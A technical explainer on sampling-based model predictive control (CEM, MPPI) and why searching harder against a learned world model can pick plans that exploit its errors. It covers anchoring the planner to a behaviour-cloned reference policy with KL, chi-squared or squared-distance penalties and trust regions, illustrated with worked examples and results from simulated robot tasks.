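# Keeping a planner close to a reference policy so that it does not exploit errors in its learned model

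## How does a sampling-based planner choose actions with a learned model?

A sampling-based planner controls a robot, vehicle or simulated body by testing actions in a model. At each step, it samples many candidate action sequences, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and acts on the ones with the best predictions. Engineers used to write these models by hand from the physics of the machine, but many planners now use neural networks trained on recorded data. These networks make mistakes, and searching for the best predictions tends to select sequences whose predictions are too favorable. One safeguard is to keep the planner close to a trusted policy, a rule that maps situations to actions.

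### The replanning loop

Take a robot arm that has to open a drawer. The *state* $s_t$ at step $t$ is the situation as the planner represents it: where the hand is, where the handle is, how far the drawer has come out. An *action* $a_t$ is one command, say a small shift of the hand in three directions plus a setting for the gripper. The *dynamics* determine which state follows, and a *reward* $r(s,a)$ puts a number on how good the step was. A *plan* $A=(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $H$ is the *planning horizon*, and the plan's *return* is the sum of its rewards:

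$$J(A)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\, r(s_h,a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, but many planners set it to 1. Some planners instead minimise a cost, which is the negative of the reward.

The planner rarely carries out a whole plan. It runs a loop that engineers call model predictive control (MPC):

1. Observe the current state.
2. Search over plans of $H$ steps, using the model to predict the return of each.
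3. Execute the first action of the plan that comes out.
4. Observe the new state and search again.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, a preprint on simulated robots, Bakshi and Bose (2026) ran this loop on a drawer task. At each of the episode's 150 steps, the planner rated 256 plans, each 20 steps long. Over the episode, it rated 38,400 plans and executed 150 actions.

Replanning limits the damage from model errors. If a robot hand lands a centimetre away from where the model predicted, the next search starts from its actual position. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Nagabandi et al., 2019) used replanning to stop errors from accumulating as a robot hand learned to rotate two balls in its palm. It also found that short horizons made the planner greedy, while prediction errors compounded over long ones. Planners conventionally execute one action before searching again,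 but some execute the first few.

### Three ways to search

*Random shooting* is the simplest search. The planner draws $N$ plans at random, predicts the return $\hat J(A_i)$ of each (the hat marks a prediction), and keeps the plan with the highest predicted return. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) combined random shooting with a neural dynamics model. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) still used it, because the dynamics model is then the only learned part. Random shooting works less well when plans contain many numbers. A plan of twenty steps with four numbers each has 80, and choosing them all at random mostly makes the hand jitter on the spot. The planner can improve its samples by adding structure to them. In a driving task, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences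 and Justifications via World Models* (2026) used only 15 plans per search, but built them from sensible pieces such as driving straight or braking.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) repeats the draw and narrows it each time:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over plans, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every action at every step.
2. Draw $N$ plans from it and predict their returns.
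3. Keep the $K$ plans with the highest predicted return, the *elites*.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites: $\mu\leftarrow\alpha\,\text{mean(elites)}+(1-\alpha)\mu$, and likewise for the variance. With $\alpha=1$ the old distribution drops out entirely.
5. Go back to step 2 for a fixed number of iterations, then return the final mean as the plan.

On the drawer task, most plans in the first round move aimlessly, and a few happen to move towards the handle. The plans in the second round resemble those few, and after some more rounds nearly all the plans reach the handle and differ only in how they pull. *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models* (Perez, Petroski Such and Karaletsos, 2018) drew 500 plans per iteration and refitted to the top 10%. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied a planner with 300 plans per iteration,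 30 elites and 30 iterations, so a single search rates 9,000 plans.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) replaces the cut between elites and the rest with a smooth weighting. The planner starts from a nominal plan $U$, often the previous step's plan moved forward by one, and adds random noise to it $N$ times. It then gives plan $i$ the weight

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\hat J(A_i)/\lambda)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\hat J(A_j)/\lambda)}$$

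and executes the first action of the weighted average $\sum_i p_iA_i$. The *temperature* $\lambda$ decides how strongly the weight concentrates. Suppose three plans have predicted returns of 10, 9 and 7. At $\lambda=10$ their weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, not far from a plain average. At $\lambda=1$ they are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and at $\lambda=0.1$ the first plan takes more than 99.99%. Low temperature therefore means hard search. (The literature is not consistent here. Some papers multiply the return by a factor instead of dividing by one, and then a larger number means harder search.)

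Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track this way. They simulated 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second. This takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the dynamics per second, so the method runs on graphics processors. Their implementation subtracts the best sampled plan's score from every plan's score before exponentiating, which avoids numerical overflow without changing the weights.

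MPPI executes a weighted average of plans, and it may never have evaluated that average with the model. If half the weight goes to plans that pass an obstacle on the left and half to plans that pass it on the right, the average can run into the obstacle.

In practice, a planner can combine the two methods. The one in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) keeps the top plans as CEM does, weights them exponentially as MPPI does, refits both the mean and the spread, and repeats. In any variant, a lower temperature, more samples or more iterations push the planner further towards top-rated plans, and this report refers to these settings together as *search strength*.

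### What the model learns, and from which data

Up to three parts of the prediction can come from a neural network. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state. A learned reward rates each step. A learned *terminal value* $V$ estimates everything that happens after the horizon, which matters if the 20 steps end with the hand on the handle and the drawer still shut. With all three, the predicted return is

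$$\hat J(A)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat r(\hat s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

The planner TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) learns all three, along with an encoder that compresses observations into a *latent* state and a policy that supplies some of the candidate plans. Other systems learn only one part. In most of their experiments, Bakshi and Bose planned with the exact simulator and learned only the reward, so that they could attribute every failure to the reward model.

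Dynamics models learn from recorded transitions. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on quadrotors, describes the usual method, which is to collect triples of state, action and next state, and choose the network weights that minimise the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual next state. A network can also learn rewards from human preferences. A labeller watches two short clips and picks the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. Training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total rewards. A *scorer* is a network that rates states or plans by a reward learned this way or by a learned value.

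Such data cover a small fraction of the plans a planner can propose. For the drawer, Bakshi and Bose had 10 scripted demonstrations and 100 noisy repetitions by a policy that imitates them. Even if each of the 80 numbers in a plan could take only three values, there would be about $10^{38}$ plans. The gaps in the data are also systematic. Rao and colleagues point out that flight data come from expert pilots, hand-designed trajectories and task logs, and that flying more adventurously to fill the gaps risks a crash. That risk doesn't constrain a planner searching in a model. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that the planner queries the model on states that candidate actions reach, and that those states generally lie outside the data. A low error on held-out recordings is weak evidence that the model is accurate on those states, because the recordings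 come from the same behaviour as the training set.

### The reference policy and distance from it

The *reference policy* is the policy that plans should stay close to. It usually comes from *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs. Cloning fits a policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions likely, by minimising $-\sum\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this means minimising the squared error between the policy's mean action and the recorded one. Cloning needs no reward and no dynamics model. The cloned policy is useful as an anchor because it stays near the recorded data, so the learned model was trained on similar states and actions.

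The cloned policy can also perform well without planning. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiments, it opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, with a true return of 898. The same search with a perfect scorer reached 1,090, so planning could improve on the clone, but it could also lose much of the return the clone already achieved.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained robot policy as its reference instead of a small clone, and it can only query that policy for actions. When the policy stops making progress, the method runs CEM on plans sampled around the policy's own next actions, because implausible actions take the world model outside its training data, where it makes errors that a planner can exploit.

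For two single plans, squared distance between their actions is the obvious measure. Policies and planners often deal in probabilities, though, and then two measures of how far a distribution $p$ has moved from a reference $q$ come up again and again. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average log of the factor by which probabilities have changed, with the average taken under $p$. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared relative change, taken under $q$:

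$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \chi^2(p\|q)=\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)^2$$

Both are zero when nothing has moved. Suppose the reference pulls the handle 99% of the time and reaches into a far corner of the workspace 1% of the time, and a planner shifts probability towards the corner:

| Planner's probability of the corner | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as the reference) | 0 | 0 |
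| 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 99 |

Between the second row and the last, KL grows about 32-fold and chi-squared about 120-fold. KL depends on the logarithm of the increase in a plan's probability and chi-squared on the increase itself, so chi-squared gives a much larger penalty when a plan goes from rare to dominant. Neither is strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions can change the result. In the 50% row, the swap lowers KL from 1.61 to 0.64.

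The formulas also apply to a planner that weights $N$ *proposals*, the candidate plans it rates at one step. Here $q$ gives each proposal weight $1/N$, and $p$ is the planner's weighting. If the planner puts all its weight on the highest-rated of 256 proposals, the KL divergence is $\ln 256\approx5.5$ and the chi-squared divergence is 255.

### Prediction error and model exploitation

Rao and colleagues describe how a learned model's errors compound. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can grow into physically implausible trajectories over a long rollout. This happens even without a planner, and anyone can measure it by replaying a recorded flight in the model. These errors don't necessarily mislead a planner. If the model overrates every proposal by 5 points, the planner still chooses the same one.

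*Model exploitation* occurs when search raises predicted return by selecting plans that benefit from the model's errors, while true return stalls or falls. Holding the model fixed and varying the search reveals this effect. Tian and colleagues did this in simulation, on a task where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, by executing CEM's current plan after every iteration. The median predicted cost fell throughout all 30 iterations, but the true cost fell only until iteration 11 and then rose. They call a plan *genuine* if it reaches the goal when the agent carries it out, and *adversarial* if it reaches the goal only in the model's prediction.

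True return can drop under harder search even without exploitation, because the planner has faults of its own, such as a horizon too short to include an upcoming fall. Repeating the search with a perfect scorer helps separate these causes. On a simulated one-legged hopper, Bakshi and Bose found that harder search cut true return from 468 to 356 with the learned scorer, but also from 575 to 396 with a perfect one, so the first drop alone doesn't establish exploitation.

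Some planners also check the chosen plan a second time. *Second Thoughts* (2026) compares it with the policy's own plan on fresh rollouts, rather than relying on the predicted returns that the search has already optimised. This removes plans that won because of favourable random noise in the model, but it can't correct for a mistake that the model makes every time.

### The anchored objective

Keeping a plan near the reference means changing what the planner maximises. In its general form the anchored objective is

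$$\max_A\;\hat J(A)-\beta\,D(A,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance from the reference policy and $\beta\ge0$ sets the price of distance in units of return. The second term is an *anchor penalty*. A *trust region* instead maximises $\hat J(A)$ subject to $D\le\varepsilon$: moving is free up to the limit and impossible beyond it. When the planner chooses weights over proposals, the same idea reads $\max_p\sum_ip_i\hat J(A_i)-\beta D(p\|q)$, and MPPI's exponential weights already solve this problem for KL with $\beta=\lambda$.

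Made-up numbers for the drawer show what the penalty can do:

| Plan | Predicted return | Distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clone | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Pull a little faster | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Reach into the corner | 14 | 9 | 2 |

With $\beta=0$ the planner reaches into the corner and earns 2. With $\beta$ between 0.5 and 2, it chooses the faster pull and earns 9. Above 2 it follows the clone and earns 8, so the penalty has removed the gain from the faster pull as well as the danger of the corner. The model's errors are the same in all three cases, and only the ranking of the plans changes. The planner has the first two columns of numbers but not the third, so it can't determine from its own objective that the good values of $\beta$ lie between 0.5 and 2.

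## Why can searching harder produce worse plans?

A plan's predicted return is its true return plus an error, $\hat J=J+e$. A planner that picks the plan with the highest $\hat J$ favours plans with a high $J$, but also plans with a high $e$. More search can therefore improve or worsen the plan it executes, depending on how the errors are spread over the plans.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose that $J$ and $e$ are independent across proposals and that each follows a standard normal distribution. The predicted return $J+e$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The largest of 256 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.83, so the best-rated of 256 plans has a predicted return of about $1.41\times2.83\approx4.0$ on average. True return and error contribute equally to this sum, so the plan's true return averages only about 2.0.

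In general, the share of the best-rated plan's predicted return that is real is $\sigma_J^2/(\sigma_J^2+\sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of true return and error. If $\sigma_e$ is three times $\sigma_J$, the best-rated plan has a predicted return of 8.9 and a true return of 0.9.

The top-rated plan's true return is disappointing, but it still beats the average of 0 from a random plan. If errors are independent of true returns, picking the top-rated plan can't do worse on average than picking at random, whatever the distributions of errors and returns. This is because, for any given error, a plan with a higher true return is more likely to be rated highest.

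Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and not in the decision. A planner in this situation is still right to execute its top-rated plan, but the plan will earn less than estimated on average.

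### A few bad plans with very high ratings

Now suppose those plans make up 99% of what the planner samples, and the other 1% are traps, with a predicted return of 10 and a true return of −5. The planner picks a trap whenever its sample contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$ for $N$ plans.

| Plans sampled | Predicted and true return without traps | Chance of a trap in the sample | Predicted and true return with traps |
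|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1% | 0.1 and −0.05 |
| 10 | 2.2 and 1.1 | 10% | 2.9 and 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 and 1.8 | 63% | 7.6 and −2.5 |
| 256 | 4.0 and 2.0 | 92% | 9.5 and −4.5 |

With traps, true return peaks at about 0.55 when the planner samples six or seven plans. Beyond that, each additional plan raises the predicted return but lowers the true return.

The traps are harmful because the largest errors occur on bad plans. This pattern is plausible for a learned model, since the unusual action sequences that lead outside its training data are also mostly bad.

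The table assumes that the planner samples once. CEM refits its distribution to the elites after each round, so one trap in an early round can shift the next round's proposals towards it, and the share of traps can keep growing in later rounds.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

The preprint by Tian and colleagues has the most detailed measurements of this effect in actual planners, all in simulation. Their world models encode camera images as latent states, and the planner scores each plan by how close the latent state it is predicted to reach is to that of a goal image. On Wall, the task with a door between two rooms, CEM's current plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations but only 39% after 30. When they extended the search to 60 iterations, success fell to 28%.

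Success fell less on two other tasks, from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door. On all three tasks, the longer search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

A change in the success rate can hide losses, since more searching may solve some new problems while spoiling the plans for others. Tian and colleagues therefore define the *adversarial rate* as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those solved by the plan from at least one iteration. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, and its final plan failed 64 of those, or 52%. Choosing the best stopping point for each problem could have solved 82% of the 148, while the best single stopping point for all of them solves 56%.

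They ran this test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The table shows how many of the problems solved at some iteration the final plan failed, with the adversarial rate in brackets:

| Task and world model | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) | not tested |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
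| Cube, LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| Push-T, LeWM | 15 of 178 (8%) | not tested |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 (6%) | not tested |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0 of 46 (0%) | not tested |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0 of 50 (0%) | not tested |

Seven combinations lose between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lose at most 8%. Both planners and all three world models appear among the seven. The rate depends on the task as well as the world model, since DINO-WM appears at both ends of the table. It can also differ between planners. On JEPA-WM's Wall problems, MPPI loses more than twice the share that CEM does.

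The adversarial rate can include failures that don't come from model error. Thirty executions give a plan thirty chances to succeed, so a plan that hovers around the edge of the goal region can count as solved and then lost. The two rates of zero suggest that this isn't a general problem, and for Wall there is much better evidence of model exploitation, because Tian and colleagues found the cause. In the training images, the agent moves twice as far per unit of action as it does in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, although its validation loss looked normal, and it predicts only half of the agent's actual movement. The failing plans exploit this error with actions that are too large. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and the success of the final plan rose from 39% to 82%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels gave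 only 42% success, measured on 50 of the problems.

So model error caused most of the losses on Wall, but the steepest decline comes from a model with a data bug. Tian and colleagues do not trace the losses on Cube and Reacher (a jointed arm) to a comparable bug.

They also looked inside the search on Wall by executing 50 candidate plans from a single iteration. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did. In the terms of the example without traps, where the real share is 50%, this corresponds to the error variance growing from about 0.2 times the variance in true cost to about 1.3 times. CEM keeps discarding plans that are visibly worse, so the remaining ones are similar in quality, and errors decide more of the ranking. (An average of 44% is still positive, though, so it can't by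 itself explain why true cost rises. On the problems that CEM loses, the relation is presumably weaker still, or reversed.)

### Why the model's own predictions don't flag these plans

If the model could be used to flag bad plans as unusual, a planner could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting bad plans, using only problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. They report each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

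Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the planned actions, such as how many fall outside the range of the training data, reached 0.63 on Wall but at most 0.56 on Cube.

These failures occur because the search spends thirty iterations making the predicted trajectory end at the goal, whether the plan is good or bad. The predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image is for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube. A closeness measure computed only from predicted states has the same weakness, since the planner can satisfy it with a wrong prediction. The planned actions are different because the agent will actually carry them out, but checking only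 their range is too weak. Clipping every action to the recorded range lowered the adversarial rate on Wall only from 52% to 37%.

### Evidence from other planners

More search often helps. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small CEM search (5 rounds of 64 plans) with a large one (30 rounds of 300), executing a single plan without replanning. With JEPA-WM, the large search raised success from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. This is compatible with the decline on Wall in Tian and colleagues' experiment, because success there also rose for the first 11 iterations, and comparing only two budgets can't reveal a peak between them.

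Zhang and Li also executed the candidates to check how well the model ranks them. On their scale, 0 means the top-rated candidate is always the best one, and 1 means it is no better than a random pick. On PointMaze and Push-T, the model scored between 0.3 and 0.4 in CEM's first round and about 0.6 in the last round of the small search. After the large search on PointMaze, JEPA-WM's top-rated candidate succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, and a random candidate from the same final round succeeded in 76.9%. Both findings fit the shrinking real share on Wall. By the end of a search, the model's ratings provide little valid information for choosing between the remaining candidates.

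On some tasks, extra search makes no difference. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) found that planning on Push-T had a 96% success rate with either 8 or 30 CEM iterations. Plans can also fail without any error in the model. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, and planners with a limited search budget still failed because they never found a good plan.

Replanning hides many of the losses. Under the standard protocol for Wall, each search stops after 10 iterations, just before the decline, and CEM reaches 88% with its second plan. A benchmark that reports only this figure does not show what happens at iteration 30.

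In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) varied the length of a single search in an episode with replanning to isolate its effect. The planner was a small network that repeatedly updates a plan using the gradient of the predicted cost. Chen tested 16 cases, pairing each of 8 Push-T scenes with each of 2 related world models. In each case, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, gave the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates, and gave all later searches 8. The planner solved 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 and 7 with 12, and no case that failed with fewer updates was solved with more.

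The whole difference comes from one scene. With one of the models, 4 updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, which succeeded, while 8 or 12 updates produced one with a predicted cost of 10.3, which failed. With the other model, the plan from 4 or 8 updates had a predicted cost of 21.7 and succeeded, while the plan from 12 updates had a predicted cost of 7.5 and failed. So a plan with a lower predicted cost can fail at a task that a plan with a higher one solves, but a single scene can't show how often that happens. Chen doesn't identify the cause, but lists wrong dynamics, a misleading distance measure and later decisions in the episode among the possible causes. Chen also didn't test CEM or MPPI in this way.

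A gap between predicted and true return does not by itself show that a planner is exploiting its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared four planners on a simulated robot that drives to goals while avoiding hazards. Two were CEM and MPPI, and the other two improve a plan by solving a series of simplified optimisation problems. Across the four planners, predicted return exceeded true return by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans, though Younger trained a separate model for each plan length. If the planners differed in how much they exploited the model, their optimism should differ too. Much of the gap probably comes from the learned terminal value, which Younger deliberately fitted to better-than-average outcomes in the data. If this raises the predicted return of every plan by the same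 amount, it does not change how the planner ranks them.

Younger also gave MPPI and CEM 128 times as many samples. On the easier of two tasks, MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while CEM's fell from 0.98 to 0.94 and CEM hit hazards in 26% of episodes, up from 18%. On the harder task, both planners' returns rose by a little over 0.1 and safety changed little. Actions in these tasks have only two dimensions, so even the smaller sample covers the space of plans fairly well.

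### When a model ranks two policies in the wrong order

The preprint *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal account of when a wrong model can mislead an optimiser. It considers policies rather than single plans and assumes finitely many states and actions. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its return under the model $T'$. The pair $(T,T')$ is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

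$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The definition concerns only order, so even a model with tiny errors is exploitable if they reverse one comparison.

One might hope for a model that is wrong in a harmless way, for instance by rating some policies as equal when they really differ, without ever reversing a pair. The main theorem excludes this for large policy sets. If the set contains an open subset, meaning some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities, then every model is exploitable unless it orders all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. (The theorem also sets aside tasks in which all policies truly earn the same.)

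The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose a change with components $x$ and $y$ alters the true return by $x$ and the predicted return by $0.8x+0.6y$. The change $x=-0.5$, $y=1$ then lowers the true return by 0.5 and raises the predicted return by 0.2. A direction like this exists wherever the gradients of the two returns don't point the same way, and small steps forwards and backwards along it give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, they must do so for all policies, because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. The model then ranks all policies correctly.

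The theorem still applies when only sensible policies are considered, whether those are all policies within a fixed margin of the best return or all nearly deterministic ones. For finite sets of policies, the question is open. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, another never earns any, and the third always lands in between. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so it is only vacuously true that every model that orders them differently from reality is exploitable.

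Since some reversal is nearly unavoidable, the useful question is how large it can be. The relaxed definition calls a pair *ε-exploitable* if both differences in the definition exceed $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's and the true next-state probabilities over all states and actions (measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). A known result, the simulation lemma, then bounds the error in any policy's return:

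$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)|\le B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If the model reverses two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, adding the two differences gives more than $2\varepsilon$. The same sum consists of one return error for each policy, so it can't exceed $2B$. Hence no reversal larger than $B$ on both sides is possible. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*

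$$H=m+\sqrt{m^2+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\delta}-1\right)},\qquad m=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$ and a model error of $\delta=0.01$, the horizon limit is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the limit only to 101 steps, in line with the paper's simpler sufficient condition, $h<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. With an error of 1% and a horizon of 10, a reversal can reduce the return by at most 0.83 out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100, it can reduce the return by almost 50 out of a possible 100. The bound is tight because some pair of models reaches it.

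### What restricting the set of plans can change

The policies within some small distance of a reference policy usually still contain an open subset, so the theorem implies that some reversal survives anchoring. But the theorem establishes only that a wrongly ordered pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be negligible, or they may both be policies the planner would never choose. A planner also compares only a finite number of proposals at each step, and the theorem doesn't establish that any of those are in the wrong order.

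The safe horizon is more encouraging, because it can be longer when the allowed policies reach only states and actions on which the model is accurate. Its $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, and a network trained on a narrow set of recordings may be almost completely wrong somewhere. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, barely more than a single step. But errors outside the region the allowed policies can reach don't affect their returns, so the same bound holds with the smaller $\delta$ of that region. This step is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the definitions. It needs a hard limit, because a soft penalty leaves the inaccurate region reachable. It also needs the model to be accurate near the reference, which closeness alone doesn't ensure. Even familiar actions can form an unfamiliar sequence. On Cube, only 3% of the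 planned actions left the recorded range, and the adversarial rate was still 16%.

In the example with traps, suppose a restriction keeps the planner's samples near a reference policy that produces a trap once in 10,000 plans instead of once in 100. The chance of a trap among 256 plans then falls from 92% to 2.5%, and the average true return rises from −4.5 to about 1.8. In the example without traps, a restriction that halves the spread of both true returns and errors lowers the true return of the best-rated plan from 2.0 to 1.0 without preventing any harm. Predicted return rises with more search in both examples, so the planner's ratings can't be used to tell them apart. Executing the plans does reveal the difference, and Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 separate test problems are enough for a first check.

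## How does a squared-distance penalty keep a plan near its reference?

The simplest way to hold a planner near a reference policy is to take a plan from that policy and charge every other plan for its squared distance from it. If $A^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference plan, the planner maximises

$$\hat J(A)-w\,\|A-A^{\text{ref}}\|^2,\qquad \|A-A^{\text{ref}}\|^2=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\|a_h-a^{\text{ref}}_h\|^2$$

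The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the plan and its reference, taken over every number in the plan. The *L2 penalty* uses this distance as $D$ in the anchored objective, with $w$ in place of $\beta$. Many robot policies output a sequence of actions at once, which can serve as the reference plan. A policy that outputs one action at a time has to run inside the learned model to produce the later actions, so those actions depend on the model's predictions.

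### A worked example

Suppose the planner can pull the drawer faster than the reference by an amount $d$ between 0 and 3. The model predicts a gain of $2d$, but the true gain is $2d-d^2$. The optimism is therefore $d^2$: zero at the reference and larger further away, as one would expect of a model trained on data near the reference. Without a penalty the planner picks $d=3$. With one, it maximises $2d-wd^2$, which peaks at $d=1/w$. (For weights below 1/3 the peak lies beyond 3, so the planner still picks 3.)

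| Weight $w$ | Chosen $d$ | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

A weight of 1 is best because the penalty then equals the optimism at every $d$, so the penalised objective equals the true gain. Halving this weight loses all of the gain, while doubling it loses only a quarter. Any weight above 0.5, however large, leaves some true gain, because a very strong penalty can at worst return the planner to the reference here.

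### Soft penalty or hard limit

A trust region with a radius of 1 also gives $d=1$ in this example, and for any single state, some radius usually gives the same result as a given weight. The two methods differ when the same setting is used in many states. If the predicted gain is $g\,d$, the penalty moves the plan in proportion to $g$, by $g/(2w)$, while the trust region moves it by the full radius whenever $g$ is positive. The table compares $w=1$ with a radius of 1 in four made-up states.

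| State | Predicted gain | True gain | Penalty: $d$ and true gain | Limit: $d$ and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $2d$ | $2d-d^2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Large gain, mostly real | $6d$ | $6d-d^2$ | 3 and 9 | 1 and 5 |
| Large gain, false | $6d$ | $-d$ | 3 and −3 | 1 and −1 |
| Tiny gain, false | $0.2d$ | $-d$ | 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 and −1 |

The penalty lets the plan move farther from the reference where the model predicts steeper gains, which is good unless those gains tend to be model errors. A fixed limit on distance caps the damage from a large error, but a tiny error can move the plan just as far. A planner can use both the penalty and the limit.

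### Where the penalty enters the search

In CEM, the penalty changes only how the planner scores its samples. In the pseudo-code of *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026), this only requires adding $w\|A_i-A^{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to the line that computes the scores. That paper instead uses a cloned policy to start the search at the policy's plan and leaves the costs unchanged, so later rounds can drift away from that plan without penalty.

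In MPPI, the penalty joins the predicted return before the planner exponentiates it. The weight of plan $i$ becomes

$$p_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat J(A_i)}{\lambda}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{w}{\lambda}\|A_i-A^{\text{ref}}\|^2\right)$$

The second factor is a Gaussian centred on the reference plan with variance $\lambda/(2w)$, so the L2 penalty is a special case of penalties based on likelihood. *ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) adds this term to MPPI. On a simulated navigation task it uses a weight of 2 and a temperature of 0.1, which gives the Gaussian a standard deviation of 0.16. For a robot arm avoiding an obstacle it uses a weight of 1 and a temperature of 30, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9. The second Gaussian is about 25 times as wide, mainly because the temperature is 300 times as high.

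The temperature affects how far one update moves the plan, but not where repeated updates settle. Im and colleagues derive where the plan settles when the predicted cost is quadratic around its minimum. If $h$ is the curvature of the cost in some direction, the plan settles a share $2w/(h+2w)$ of the way from that minimum back to the reference. With $w=1$, the share is 20% in a direction with a curvature of 8 and 80% in a direction with a curvature of 0.5. The plan therefore stays closest to the reference in directions where the action has little effect on predicted cost. Im and colleagues treat this shift as a bias to keep small, because they are concerned with a policy that doesn't suit the task. When the minimum comes from a model error, the shift protects the planner, but only weakly if the false prediction has high curvature.

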